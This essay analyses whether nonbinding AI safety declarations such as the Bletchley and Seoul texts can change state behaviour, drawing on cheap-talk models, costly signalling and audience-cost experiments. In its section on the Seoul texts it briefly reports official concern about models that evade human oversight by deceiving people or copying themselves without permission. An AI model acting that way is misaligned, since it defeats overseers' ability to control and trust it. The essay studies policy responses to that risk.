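# How nonbinding AI safety declarations could constrain states

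## What the AI safety declarations promise and why states left them nonbinding

Since 2023, governments have published joint statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, most of them through a series of international summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produced their own statements. The early statements focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

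All of these texts are nonbinding declarations, which are public joint statements by governments that create no legal obligation and carry no penalty for breach. A declaration may still constrain a state in practice, by leading it to act differently than it otherwise would have. Whether that happens depends partly on the wording, which is far more demanding in some passages than in others.

The main declarations up to November 2026 were:

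| Date | Declaration | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders' statement and code of conduct for AI developers (Hiroshima Process) | G7 |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley chair's statement on safety testing | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies |
| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | UN members, by consensus |
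| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
| 16 November 2024 | Statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons | United States and China |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | China, France, India and others, without the United States or the United Kingdom |
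| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Governments at India's AI Impact Summit |

### The Bletchley Declaration

The original participants included the United States, China, Kenya, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the declaration as the first major international one on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

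*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses its strongest language to describe danger. The signatories warned of a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or because developers fail to keep the models in line with human intentions. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and concluded that cooperation was the best way to address them. This shared-risk framing describes the dangers of advanced AI as common to all states, so that each has a reason to want the others safe. A government that accepts it will find it harder to argue that an unsafe laboratory on its territory is a purely domestic matter.

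The signatories "resolve" to work together on safe AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of scientific research, and keep a global dialogue going. They also plan to identify shared risks and build "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that national approaches may differ. These commitments cover only discussion, research, and policies that each state designs for itself. The only item with a date is the hope of meeting again in 2024.

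The language on companies is weaker. The signatories affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities, but no government committed to requiring any of this.

The sentence that comes closest to promising action on frontier AI commits signatories to little. In it, the governments "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation", to broaden it to further countries, and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, through existing international bodies and future summits. "Intensify" has no baseline, so one extra meeting a year might satisfy it. A government can identify and understand risks without changing any policy. Only "act" goes further, but "as appropriate" lets each government decide when to act, so one that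 never does can say that action was never appropriate. The sentence also sets no deadline and gives nobody the job of checking compliance.

A signatory would still plainly contradict the word "sustain" if it abandoned all international work on frontier risk or announced that the risks needed no common attention. The sentence therefore commits a government to keep discussing the risks with other states, but requires it to do very little as a result.

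### The two Seoul texts

The next summit, in May 2024, produced one text for leaders and another for ministers. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the first, which the UK government published as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). It treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. It describes danger more mildly than its predecessor and does not use the word "catastrophic". It comes closest to presenting the risk as shared in a clause recognising that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI".

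The leaders were more concrete about institutions. They supported one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety. The annex mentions sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and exchanging evaluations, but introduces them with the words "these steps may include".

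More countries joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which was agreed a day later. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the statement and lists the 27 countries that joined, along with the EU. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from this list, while Mexico appears for the first time. China's absence is the most serious, because a claim that all states share a risk is less convincing when a leading AI developer does not repeat it.

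The ministers described the risks more precisely than any earlier summit text had. They wrote that a severe risk could come from a model that gives non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They recognised a role for themselves in setting up frameworks to manage such risks. They also planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risk would be severe unless someone reduced it. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

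Of the three texts, that passage comes closest to promising a deliverable with a deadline. An outsider could check for the proposals in February 2025. But ministers who arrived in France without any would not have broken their word, because they had stated only a plan and an ambition. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* obscured some of this by reporting that more than two dozen countries had "committed to developing shared risk thresholds".

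### What "nonbinding" means in law

Whether a text is a treaty depends on whether the participants intended to take on legal obligations, not on a fixed formula. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works to clarify and codify international law, is now trying to set out how to identify that intention. In *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026), the chair of its drafting committee presented a definition in June 2026 for the Commission's provisional adoption. It covers written agreements between states, between international organisations, or between the two, that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law.

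Under the committee's draft, a clause stating that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended, although other provisions may contradict it. Where there is no such clause, lawyers weigh the evidence as a whole, including the circumstances in which the participants adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards. The text's title is weak evidence, since the International Court of Justice held in 2017 that a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty.

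The Bletchley Declaration does not state its legal status, but its wording and structure clearly indicate that it is nonbinding. It has no provisions for ratification, entry into force or disputes, and it uses "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage" where a treaty would use "shall". US practice supports this reading. Under the federal regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, a document with only political or moral weight is not an international agreement. The regulation's example is the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 accord on security and human rights in Europe. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators to confirm with the other side that a text creates no binding obligations, but accepts that such a text "may carry significant moral or political weight".

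Fife explained that the Commission's draft includes the words "as such" because a nonbinding agreement may still have legal relevance, for example as evidence of how states interpret a treaty they have already joined. It may also have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

Legal force is only one measure of how hard or soft an agreement is. Political scientists also consider how precise its terms are and whether it gives a third party authority to interpret them or settle disputes. A hard version of the Bletchley sentence might say that each party shall, by a certain date, require safety tests for every model above a stated level of computing power and report the results to an inspectorate. The actual sentence is soft in all three respects. The Seoul ministers described the risks more precisely but added no obligation or inspectorate.

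### Why governments choose such texts

Informal agreements are common in international politics, even on serious matters. *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives the example of exchange rates, which governments had managed since the 1970s through informal understandings such as the Plaza and Louvre accords. A treaty makes a promise more credible because the state stakes its reputation on keeping it. Lipson argues that governments give up some of that credibility in informal agreements so that they can act quickly, avoid a conspicuous national pledge, bypass ratification, and remain free to change or renounce the agreement.

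The governments did not explain in the AI declarations why they left them nonbinding, so possible reasons can only be judged by how well they fit the facts. Speed is one that fits well. The Seoul declaration came less than seven months after Bletchley, while the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980, after 35 states had ratified it. If an AI treaty took that long, several generations of AI models would appear before it entered into force.

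Ratification is especially hard in the United States, where a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Lipson describes how the Reagan administration handled SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union that the Senate had not approved. In 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets also held back, but President Reagan kept criticising it and left unclear which parts the country would observe. A nonbinding declaration gives a government the same latitude from the start. Since September 2023 American law has required the State Department to send Congress certain nonbinding instruments, but Congress does not have to approve them.

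Leaving is just as easy, and a government can abandon the Bletchley Declaration without giving notice. During the last years of the Bretton Woods currency system, European central banks also had only a tacit agreement not to exchange their large dollar holdings for gold. Germany and France abandoned it when they concluded that the United States had stopped keeping its side of the bargain, and the system fell apart.

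The wish to avoid visible pledges applies less well here, because the summits were designed for publicity. But the wording does hide what governments intend. A government drafting strict legislation and one planning to do nothing can both accept "as appropriate", and their signatures don't show which is which. The Basic Principles Agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972 is a precedent. Lipson calls it vague and notes that it wrongly suggested American acceptance of the Soviet position on peaceful coexistence. The political scientist Alexander George called it "a pseudoagreement". Some of the consensus at Bletchley may also have been only apparent.

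Two further reasons come from research on soft law, the general name for agreements with weak obligations, loose terms or little delegation. Soft terms let governments cooperate while still learning about a problem, and they let dissimilar governments sign the same text. Both conditions held at Bletchley. The signatories wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were "not fully understood", and the European Union was pursuing much stricter regulation than the British hosts. Ritchie and colleagues observe that the United Kingdom lacks America's influence over the AI industry, the EU's power over markets and China's economic weight. It could bring all three together, but it probably could not have obtained a treaty from them.

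### What early commentators expected of Bletchley

The UK government, which hosted the summit, called the declaration a "landmark agreement" in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). There was enthusiasm outside government too. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023), then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw "a major diplomatic breakthrough". Staff at Carnegie, a think tank, had advised on parts of the summit.

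His optimism rested partly on a mistake. He wrote that 28 governments, including China, had joined a commitment to test advanced models before release, but the Bletchley Declaration contains no such commitment. A separate document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records the outcome of the session on testing. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies took part in that session, but China did not.

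In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, welcomed a consensus that included Kenya, the United States and China as a sign that governments had more room for agreement than people often supposed. But he wrote that the test would be whether governments cooperated on concrete steps, and he wanted the Seoul summit to produce agreement on international standards and monitoring.

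Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave the least enthusiastic of these assessments. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, he called the declaration "a statement of intent" and cited a policymaker who expected no binding international rules on AI anytime soon. Frank still thought China's participation was valuable because it gave the two sides a common language for discussing shared interests. The same policymaker thought the G7 code of conduct could similarly help like-minded allies settle basic principles, so that a wider group could take up more ambitious proposals later.

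These hopes all depend on words without legal force changing what governments later do, and political scientists have described four ways this could happen. Cheap talk, a statement that a government can make without giving anything up, can change a rival's behaviour when both sides would benefit from knowing each other's intentions. Audience costs are the political damage a government suffers, at home or abroad, for breaking a public commitment. Rhetorical entrapment occurs when a government's earlier arguments force it to act against its current preferences. A norm is a shared expectation about how a given kind of state ought to behave, and a norm cascade is its rapid spread once enough states, or the states that matter most, have adopted it.

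## Cheap talk: when statements that cost nothing can change what a rival does

The AI safety declarations are close to pure cheap talk, since a government gives up almost nothing by signing one. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such statements need not be empty. They can affect payoffs, meaning what each side gains or loses, through the listener's actions. If a lie would lead the listener into a mistake that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

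Their example is a job applicant who knows her own ability while the employer does not. If she would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, she will describe herself honestly and the employer can believe her. If she wants the harder job regardless of her ability because it pays more, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. Governments can be in either position when they describe how dangerous AI is or say what they plan to do about it.

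### Describing a risk to a rival

Suppose one government has tested an advanced AI model and knows its true risk, *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second government knows only that every value is equally likely. The first sends a message, and the second then chooses a level of caution, *a*. The second government wants *a* to match *t*. The first wants *a* to be higher than *t* by an amount *b*, the bias, perhaps because a rival that slows down is easier to beat. The second government loses (*a* − *t*)² and the first loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)².

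Exact reports cannot work here. If the second government took them at face value, the first would add *b* to every figure. If the second learned to subtract *b*, the first would add 2*b*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that vaguer messages can still be credible. The first government reveals only which of a few categories the risk falls into. To exaggerate, it would have to report a higher category, and that might produce more caution than even it wants.

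The bias determines how many categories are possible. A sender whose risk lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two messages on either side, or it would misreport its risk. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, uses this condition to derive an equation for the boundaries, which implies that each category is 4*b* wider than the one below. If the lowest category has width *w*, then *N* categories have a total width of *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. That total must equal 1 and *w* must be positive, so *N* categories are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

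With *b* = 0.1, the expression is 0.4 for two categories and 1.2 for three, so the sender can convey two at most. The upper category is 0.4 wider than the lower, which puts the cut at 0.3. The receiver chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender that knows the risk is exactly 0.3 would like caution of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Even this crude message cuts the receiver's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031.

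A smaller bias allows finer distinctions, with three categories at *b* = 0.05 and seven at *b* = 0.01. At *b* = 0.25 the expression for two categories equals 1, so messages convey nothing at that bias or above. They can also convey nothing at lower values, because, as Sobel (2007) notes in *Cheap Talk*, there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker has no reason to choose its words carefully. Farrell and Rabin find that outcome implausible between people who share a language and have no reason to lie, since listeners normally start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

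The categories are also unequal. With *b* = 0.1, a reassurance means the risk is between 0 and 0.3, while a warning means it is between 0.3 and 1. If a government that wants its rivals to slow down warns of catastrophe, as the Bletchley signatories did, the rivals can infer only that the risk is not small. A government that wants foreign regulators to relax has the opposite bias, so its warnings would be more precise than its reassurances.

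The summits differ from this model in ways that could help communication. They bring governments together repeatedly, and Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, found that a longer exchange of messages improves on a single one for biases between 0.125 and about 0.35, so the limit of 0.25 does not hold for extended talks. Several governments may also have tested the same AI model. Wolitzky describes how a listener can give two informed senders a reason to be honest by comparing their reports and responding to any disagreement in a way that hurts both. He warns that such a response may not exist in practice.

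Comparisons can be credible even when claims about the overall level of danger are not. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two products wants the customer to buy either one. Praising both doesn't help, but the seller can honestly say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a government that always wants more caution from others might still be believed when it says it worries more about biological misuse than about cyberattacks. Its ranking would lose credibility if it had a commercial or military reason to emphasize one danger over the other.

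### Promising restraint

When a government announces its plans, listeners have to ask whether it will still want to carry them out. Suppose two states each choose whether to race ahead with AI or restrain themselves. The table lists State A's payoff first and State B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state does best if both hold back, but restraint is dangerous if the other state races. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Restraint gives A an average of 4*p*, and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent will race even though it would prefer mutual restraint, and a statement that raised its estimate to 70 percent would change its decision.

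If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, racing gives A 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every possible value of *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Promises don't change what either side does here, because A would break its own promise and would race even if it fully believed B's.

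Between these two games, the threshold for restraint rises with the temptation to race. If racing against a restrained rival is worth *T*, restraint is the better choice only if *p* exceeds 2/(6 − *T*). The threshold is 80 percent when *T* is 3.5 and reaches 100 percent when *T* is 4.

The first game looks promising for diplomacy because a state that expects others to believe its promise has a reason to keep it. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that this is not enough, because a state that plans to race would also promise restraint. It gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

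Suppose half of all governments intend to restrain themselves, and all of them sign a declaration. If every government that plans to race also signs, the estimated chance that a signatory intends restraint stays at 50 percent. It rises above the threshold of 2/3 only if fewer than half of the racers sign. Rivals therefore learn little about a government from its signature on a text that everyone can easily accept.

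Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument forceful but suspected that talk would still do much to help players cooperate. Charness tested the question with 252 participants in Barcelona, most of them students. One of the games had the same threshold of 2/3. Without messages, both players chose the cooperative option 21 percent of the time. When one player first sent a written message about what they intended to do, the figure was 84 percent, which clearly contradicted Aumann's prediction.

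Two other results from the same study are less encouraging. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised cooperation in 79 percent of messages, but only about one in ten of those who promised it kept their word. Cooperation was also much less reliable when senders had to choose their action before writing the message. Two of six groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped, and two remained mixed. Choosing before writing may be closer to international politics, where a government has often decided on its AI programme before it arrives at a summit.

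Declarations also involve many speakers at once. Charness reports an earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages before a game of Aumann's type. The messages raised the share of cooperative choices from 19 to 42 percent, but most pairs still failed to cooperate. All these players risked only small sums of money, and none had to fear that a rival would gain a lasting military advantage.

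### What shared-risk framing could change

A declaration may do more by changing what governments think the payoffs are than by conveying promises. A government might value winning the race by cutting corners at 5. If it comes to believe that an unsafe model could escape control or help terrorists wherever its developers are based, that value might fall to 3. The government would then no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances about what its rival will do would start to matter.

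The shared-risk framing in the declarations is an attempt to establish this belief, which both sides need to hold. A government that sees the danger but thinks its rival still values victory at 5 will expect the rival to race, and will race too. A joint statement gives each side some evidence of how the other sees the situation.

Aumann's problem applies to that evidence too. A government that privately expects to gain from a race would also want its rival to believe that everyone loses. Test results and scientific assessments are more persuasive than the signature because the rival can examine them. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues for this kind of evidence. If developers and governments cannot show that their AI work is safe for outsiders, he expects more of them to cut corners for fear of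 losing to less careful competitors. He also notes that such evidence is hard to provide without revealing commercial or military secrets.

### Signals that cost something

When words alone are not credible, a government can send a costly signal, a statement or act whose cost would deter an insincere state from imitating it. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts these signals into four categories by when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applies the same categories to AI. It was published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

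| Signal | How the cost works | Example from AI | Credibility at zero, low and high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Paid now and never recovered | Large investments in testing facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Paid later, only if the state breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Installment cost | Paid later, whatever the state does | Continuing verification of AI systems | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
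| Reducible cost | Paid now, but offset if the state keeps its word | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

The last column comes from Quek's experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about a country that threatened war over territory. The country had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to its threat, where 10 was extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

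When the cost was low, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs were no more credible than a free threat. When it was high, sunk costs and tied hands were clearly more credible, but the gain for installment costs was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs raised credibility whether the cost was low or high. If the same holds for AI, a token contribution to a testing programme may reassure a rival no more than a declaration does.

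The ratings for a free threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the experiments, so the wording of each scenario probably affected the answers, and comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Quek tested threats of war, whereas the AI declarations concern caution and cooperation. A public may find it easier to believe that a state will fight for something it wants than that it will give something up.

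Only some costs change what a state prefers to do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing against a restrained rival yields 5. A sunk cost of 1.5 lowers every payoff by the same amount, so racing remains the better choice. If the state bears that cost only when it races, racing yields 3.5 against a restrained rival and 0.5 against a racing one. Restraint is then better whenever the chance that the rival holds back is above one half. Tied hands, which include public promises that would be embarrassing to break, can therefore make talk useful in a game where it otherwise would not be.

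### When power shifts or a government changes

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a much harder case, in which the United States is about to develop AI powerful enough to overwhelm any rival. They call this outcome a decisive strategic advantage and regard it as far from certain. A rival that feared it might start a war to prevent it. To avoid this, the United States would need to convince the rival that it would not use its new power to threaten the rival's survival.

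The first difficulty is the power shift problem. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a state that has become far richer and stronger. In the formal model, an aggressive government gains *V*<sub>D</sub> from dominating its rival and incurs a penalty *m* if it breaks its promise. Tied hands prevent it from breaking the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*<sub>D</sub>. If domination were worth 100 and the penalty were 20, the government would break its promise and gain a net 80. A large enough penalty would restrain the government whether or not it was aggressive, but would not reveal which it was.

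Sunk costs of any size fail in this model. Once the state has paid, the cost is the same whether or not it attacks, so an aggressive government compares *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m* with −*m* and chooses domination. The rival also cannot identify an aggressive government by its refusal to pay. Such a government gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so any cost high enough to deter it would also deter the restrained one. Installment costs have the same weakness.

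Reducible costs work better, provided they too are at least as large as the gain from domination. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. They call the idea speculative and doubt that the United States would currently accept such a loss of sovereignty.

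Their second difficulty, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A sincere government may lose an election, or its leaders may become more ambitious as their power grows. Let *q* be the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, *c* the rival's loss from war, and *V*<sub>B</sub> its larger loss from being dominated. The rival loses *c* for certain if it fights and *qV*<sub>B</sub> on average if it waits, so it holds back only if *q* is no greater than *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. It can tolerate a 20 percent chance of a change if domination would be five times as bad as war, but only a 5 percent chance if domination would be twenty times as bad.

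These results assume that overwhelming power is coming and that the rival knows it. Real governments are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, who would get it and how the winner would behave. Patell and Guest conclude that less reassurance may then be enough. They class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk but see some value in them, because repeated statements provide weak evidence of a government's aims and regular meetings can reveal early that those aims have changed. The AI safety declarations also contain much smaller commitments than a promise never to exploit military supremacy. A modest penalty might get a state to keep a promise to share test results even if it could not stop a bid for dominance.

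### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The United States and China have tried an informal promise in a field where cheating is profitable and hard to prove. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets through hacking to help its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage and included no inspections or penalties. Within two months, China had made a similar commitment to Britain, and the G20 had endorsed the same principle.

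In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that network intrusions by 72 hacking groups it linked to China had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and was steepest in the months before it. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers linked to China had targeted seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the weeks after the pledge.

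The timing suggests that American pressure mattered more than the promise. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and those who profited from their work, and by late August newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate shortly before his visit. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, which may have disrupted hacking for reasons unrelated to the promise or American pressure.

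In terms of the games above, the threat of sanctions lowered the payoff from stealing, and the pledge made clear which conduct would bring them. This is a useful role for cheap talk, but it depends on the threat. By November 2018, the two countries were in a trade war, and a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The following month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over a long campaign of commercial theft, which they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. One plausible explanation for the relapse is that China already faced broad tariffs and had less to lose by breaking its word, although hacking may also have moved from the military to intelligence agencies that were better at hiding it.

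### The 2022 statement on nuclear war

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985. Like the AI declarations, the statement presented a danger as shared. It was also a claim about payoffs, because if nobody can win a nuclear war, nobody gains by starting one.

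Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Vladimir Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and on 27 February he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a higher state of alert. He could do this without denying the January statement. A leader can believe that nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone and still use the fear of it to keep others out of a conventional war, and Putin's threat was more frightening because the states agreed about the danger.

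The five governments had also said they wanted to prevent an arms race. The US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 400 operational nuclear warheads in 2022 and more than 600 by mid-2024. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023.

No state has used a nuclear weapon since the statement, but none had done so in the previous 76 years either, so its signatories can claim little credit. Any of the five would probably have signed regardless of its plans, in which case its signature revealed nothing about them. The statement also left every government free to decide what preventing nuclear war required. In November 2024, the United States and China made a narrower statement that at least named a specific decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, that they would keep under human control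 and not hand to AI.

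## Audience costs: punishment for breaking a public promise

Audience costs are one way for a government to limit its own future choices. If voters, legislators or party colleagues would punish a leader for breaking a public promise, foreign governments have some reason to believe the promise.

The theory began with military threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Escalation is therefore some evidence that a leader is willing to fight, because one with no intention of fighting would be wary of letting the cost build up. After enough public threats, a government that began the crisis unwilling to fight may also come to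 prefer fighting to retreating.

Fearon distinguished audience costs from the harm of losing the dispute. A state that gives up territory loses the territory whether or not its leader had promised to defend it. The audience cost is only the additional damage from having made the threat.

The same reasoning applies to a promise of restraint. A leader makes a commitment in public and later breaks it. Someone notices, people with power over the leader disapprove, and the leader loses votes, support in the legislature or even the job as a result. Foreign governments can foresee this, so they believe the promise before the leader has done anything to keep it. If they doubt any step in the sequence, they treat the promise as cheap talk.

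### When the expected punishment outweighs the gain

Let *g* be the leader's gain from breaking the promise, *a* the audience cost if people notice the breach, and *q* the probability that they notice. Breaking the promise brings *g* for certain and costs *qa* on average, so the leader keeps it if

*qa* ≥ *g*

Suppose *a* is 10 and *g* is 5. If *q*, the chance that the public finds out about a breach, is 0.3, the expected punishment is 3, so the leader gains 2 on average by breaking the promise. If *q* is 0.6, the expected punishment is 6, and the leader does better by keeping the promise. The public would be equally angry about a breach in both cases. To deter a breach, *q* has to be at least *g*/*a*, which is 0.5 here.

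Vague wording lowers *q* even when a government hides nothing. To notice a breach, people have to learn what the government did and recognise that it contradicts the promise. If they have an 80 percent chance of learning what it did and then a 75 percent chance of recognising the contradiction, *q* is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. With a phrase such as "as appropriate", people can see the government's conduct just as easily, but the government can argue that the promise allowed it. If this halves the chance that people recognise a breach, *q* drops to 0.3 and the leader breaks the promise.

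A vague promise can still constrain a leader. If *q* is 0.3 and *a* is 10, the leader keeps the promise whenever the gain from breaking it is 3 or less. A government might therefore keep sending officials to AI summits, which takes little effort, while ignoring any part of a declaration that would slow its companies.

Imperfect detection also raises the punishment needed to stop a race. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a penalty of 1.5 for racing was enough to make restraint worthwhile for a state that trusted its rival. If only half of all breaches were detected, the audience would have to impose a penalty of 3 to have the same average effect.

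### What survey experiments have found

Audience costs are hard to observe directly in real crises, because leaders who expect punishment avoid making threats they would not carry out. Researchers therefore use survey experiments, in which they change one detail of an invented story and compare people's reactions.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used this method to study threats. American participants read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president threatened to use force and then did nothing, while in another the president stayed out from the start. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. A later experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz found a difference of about 22 points.

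These figures may reflect more than a dislike of broken promises. Some participants may have disapproved because they wanted military action, and others because they disliked the threat. People may also infer from a failed threat that the president is incompetent. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) reports an experiment that addressed this by telling participants whether Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When participants expected success, they judged a president who stayed out without making a threat more harshly, so backing down from a threat hurt a president less by comparison.

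In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) tried to separate people's dislike of inconsistency from their views on the policy. He recruited about 3,500 Americans online and told them that the president had restricted imports of metal brackets from Europe to protect jobs at an American manufacturer. Some participants also read that the restrictions violated free trade agreements and that Europe would sue. Approval of the president was 68.8 percent among people who read no argument against the restrictions and 58.0 percent among those who read about the agreements. An argument that the restrictions would eliminate other American jobs hardly changed approval.

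The effect of the broken agreement depended on what participants thought about trade:

| View of international trade | Approval, no opposing argument | Approval, told of the broken agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 points |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 points |
| Government should discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 points |

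Chaudoin concluded that people with firm views hardly react to inconsistency. Supporters of free trade already had a reason to dislike the restrictions, and opponents liked them too much to care about the agreements. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because even the 14-point drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But a follow-up experiment was consistent with his conclusion: when he first asked people leading questions about trade and unemployment, the effect of the broken agreement shrank from about 10 points to 2.4.

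In another follow-up, with about 500 participants, Chaudoin varied the reason given for objecting to the breach. Some participants read that the United States would be going back on its word, others that Europe would retaliate, and others that a court would find the restrictions illegal. Each reason lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, although the result for going back on one's word was not quite statistically significant. The first reason matters for nonbinding declarations because a government that breaks one goes back on its word but does not break the law.

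### Pledges and criticism under the Paris Agreement

Climate policy is a closer comparison to AI than trade is. The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but each country chooses its own target for cutting emissions and faces no formal penalty for missing it. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) asked 2,230 American adults to imagine either that the United States had joined the agreement and pledged a 25 percent cut, or that it had stayed out and pledged nothing. Participants then chose between doing nothing and making that cut, which would cost each household $32 a month. Support for the cut was 64 percent without a pledge and 78 percent with one.

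Pledges were most likely to create a majority for policies of moderate cost, because most people accepted cheap measures without a pledge and rejected very expensive ones even with one. An ambitious pledge reduced support for useful measures that fell short of it, while a modest pledge made modest measures look good enough. An AI declaration that promises little more than cooperation could also make modest measures look good enough, since a government can satisfy it with a few meetings and then claim to have kept its word.

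Tingley and Tomz then studied what happens when other countries publicly criticise a government for falling short of a pledge, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022). In their main experiment, 2,884 Americans read that the United States had pledged a 25 percent cut. The researchers varied how much of the cut the United States made and whether "many countries" said it should be ashamed of itself.

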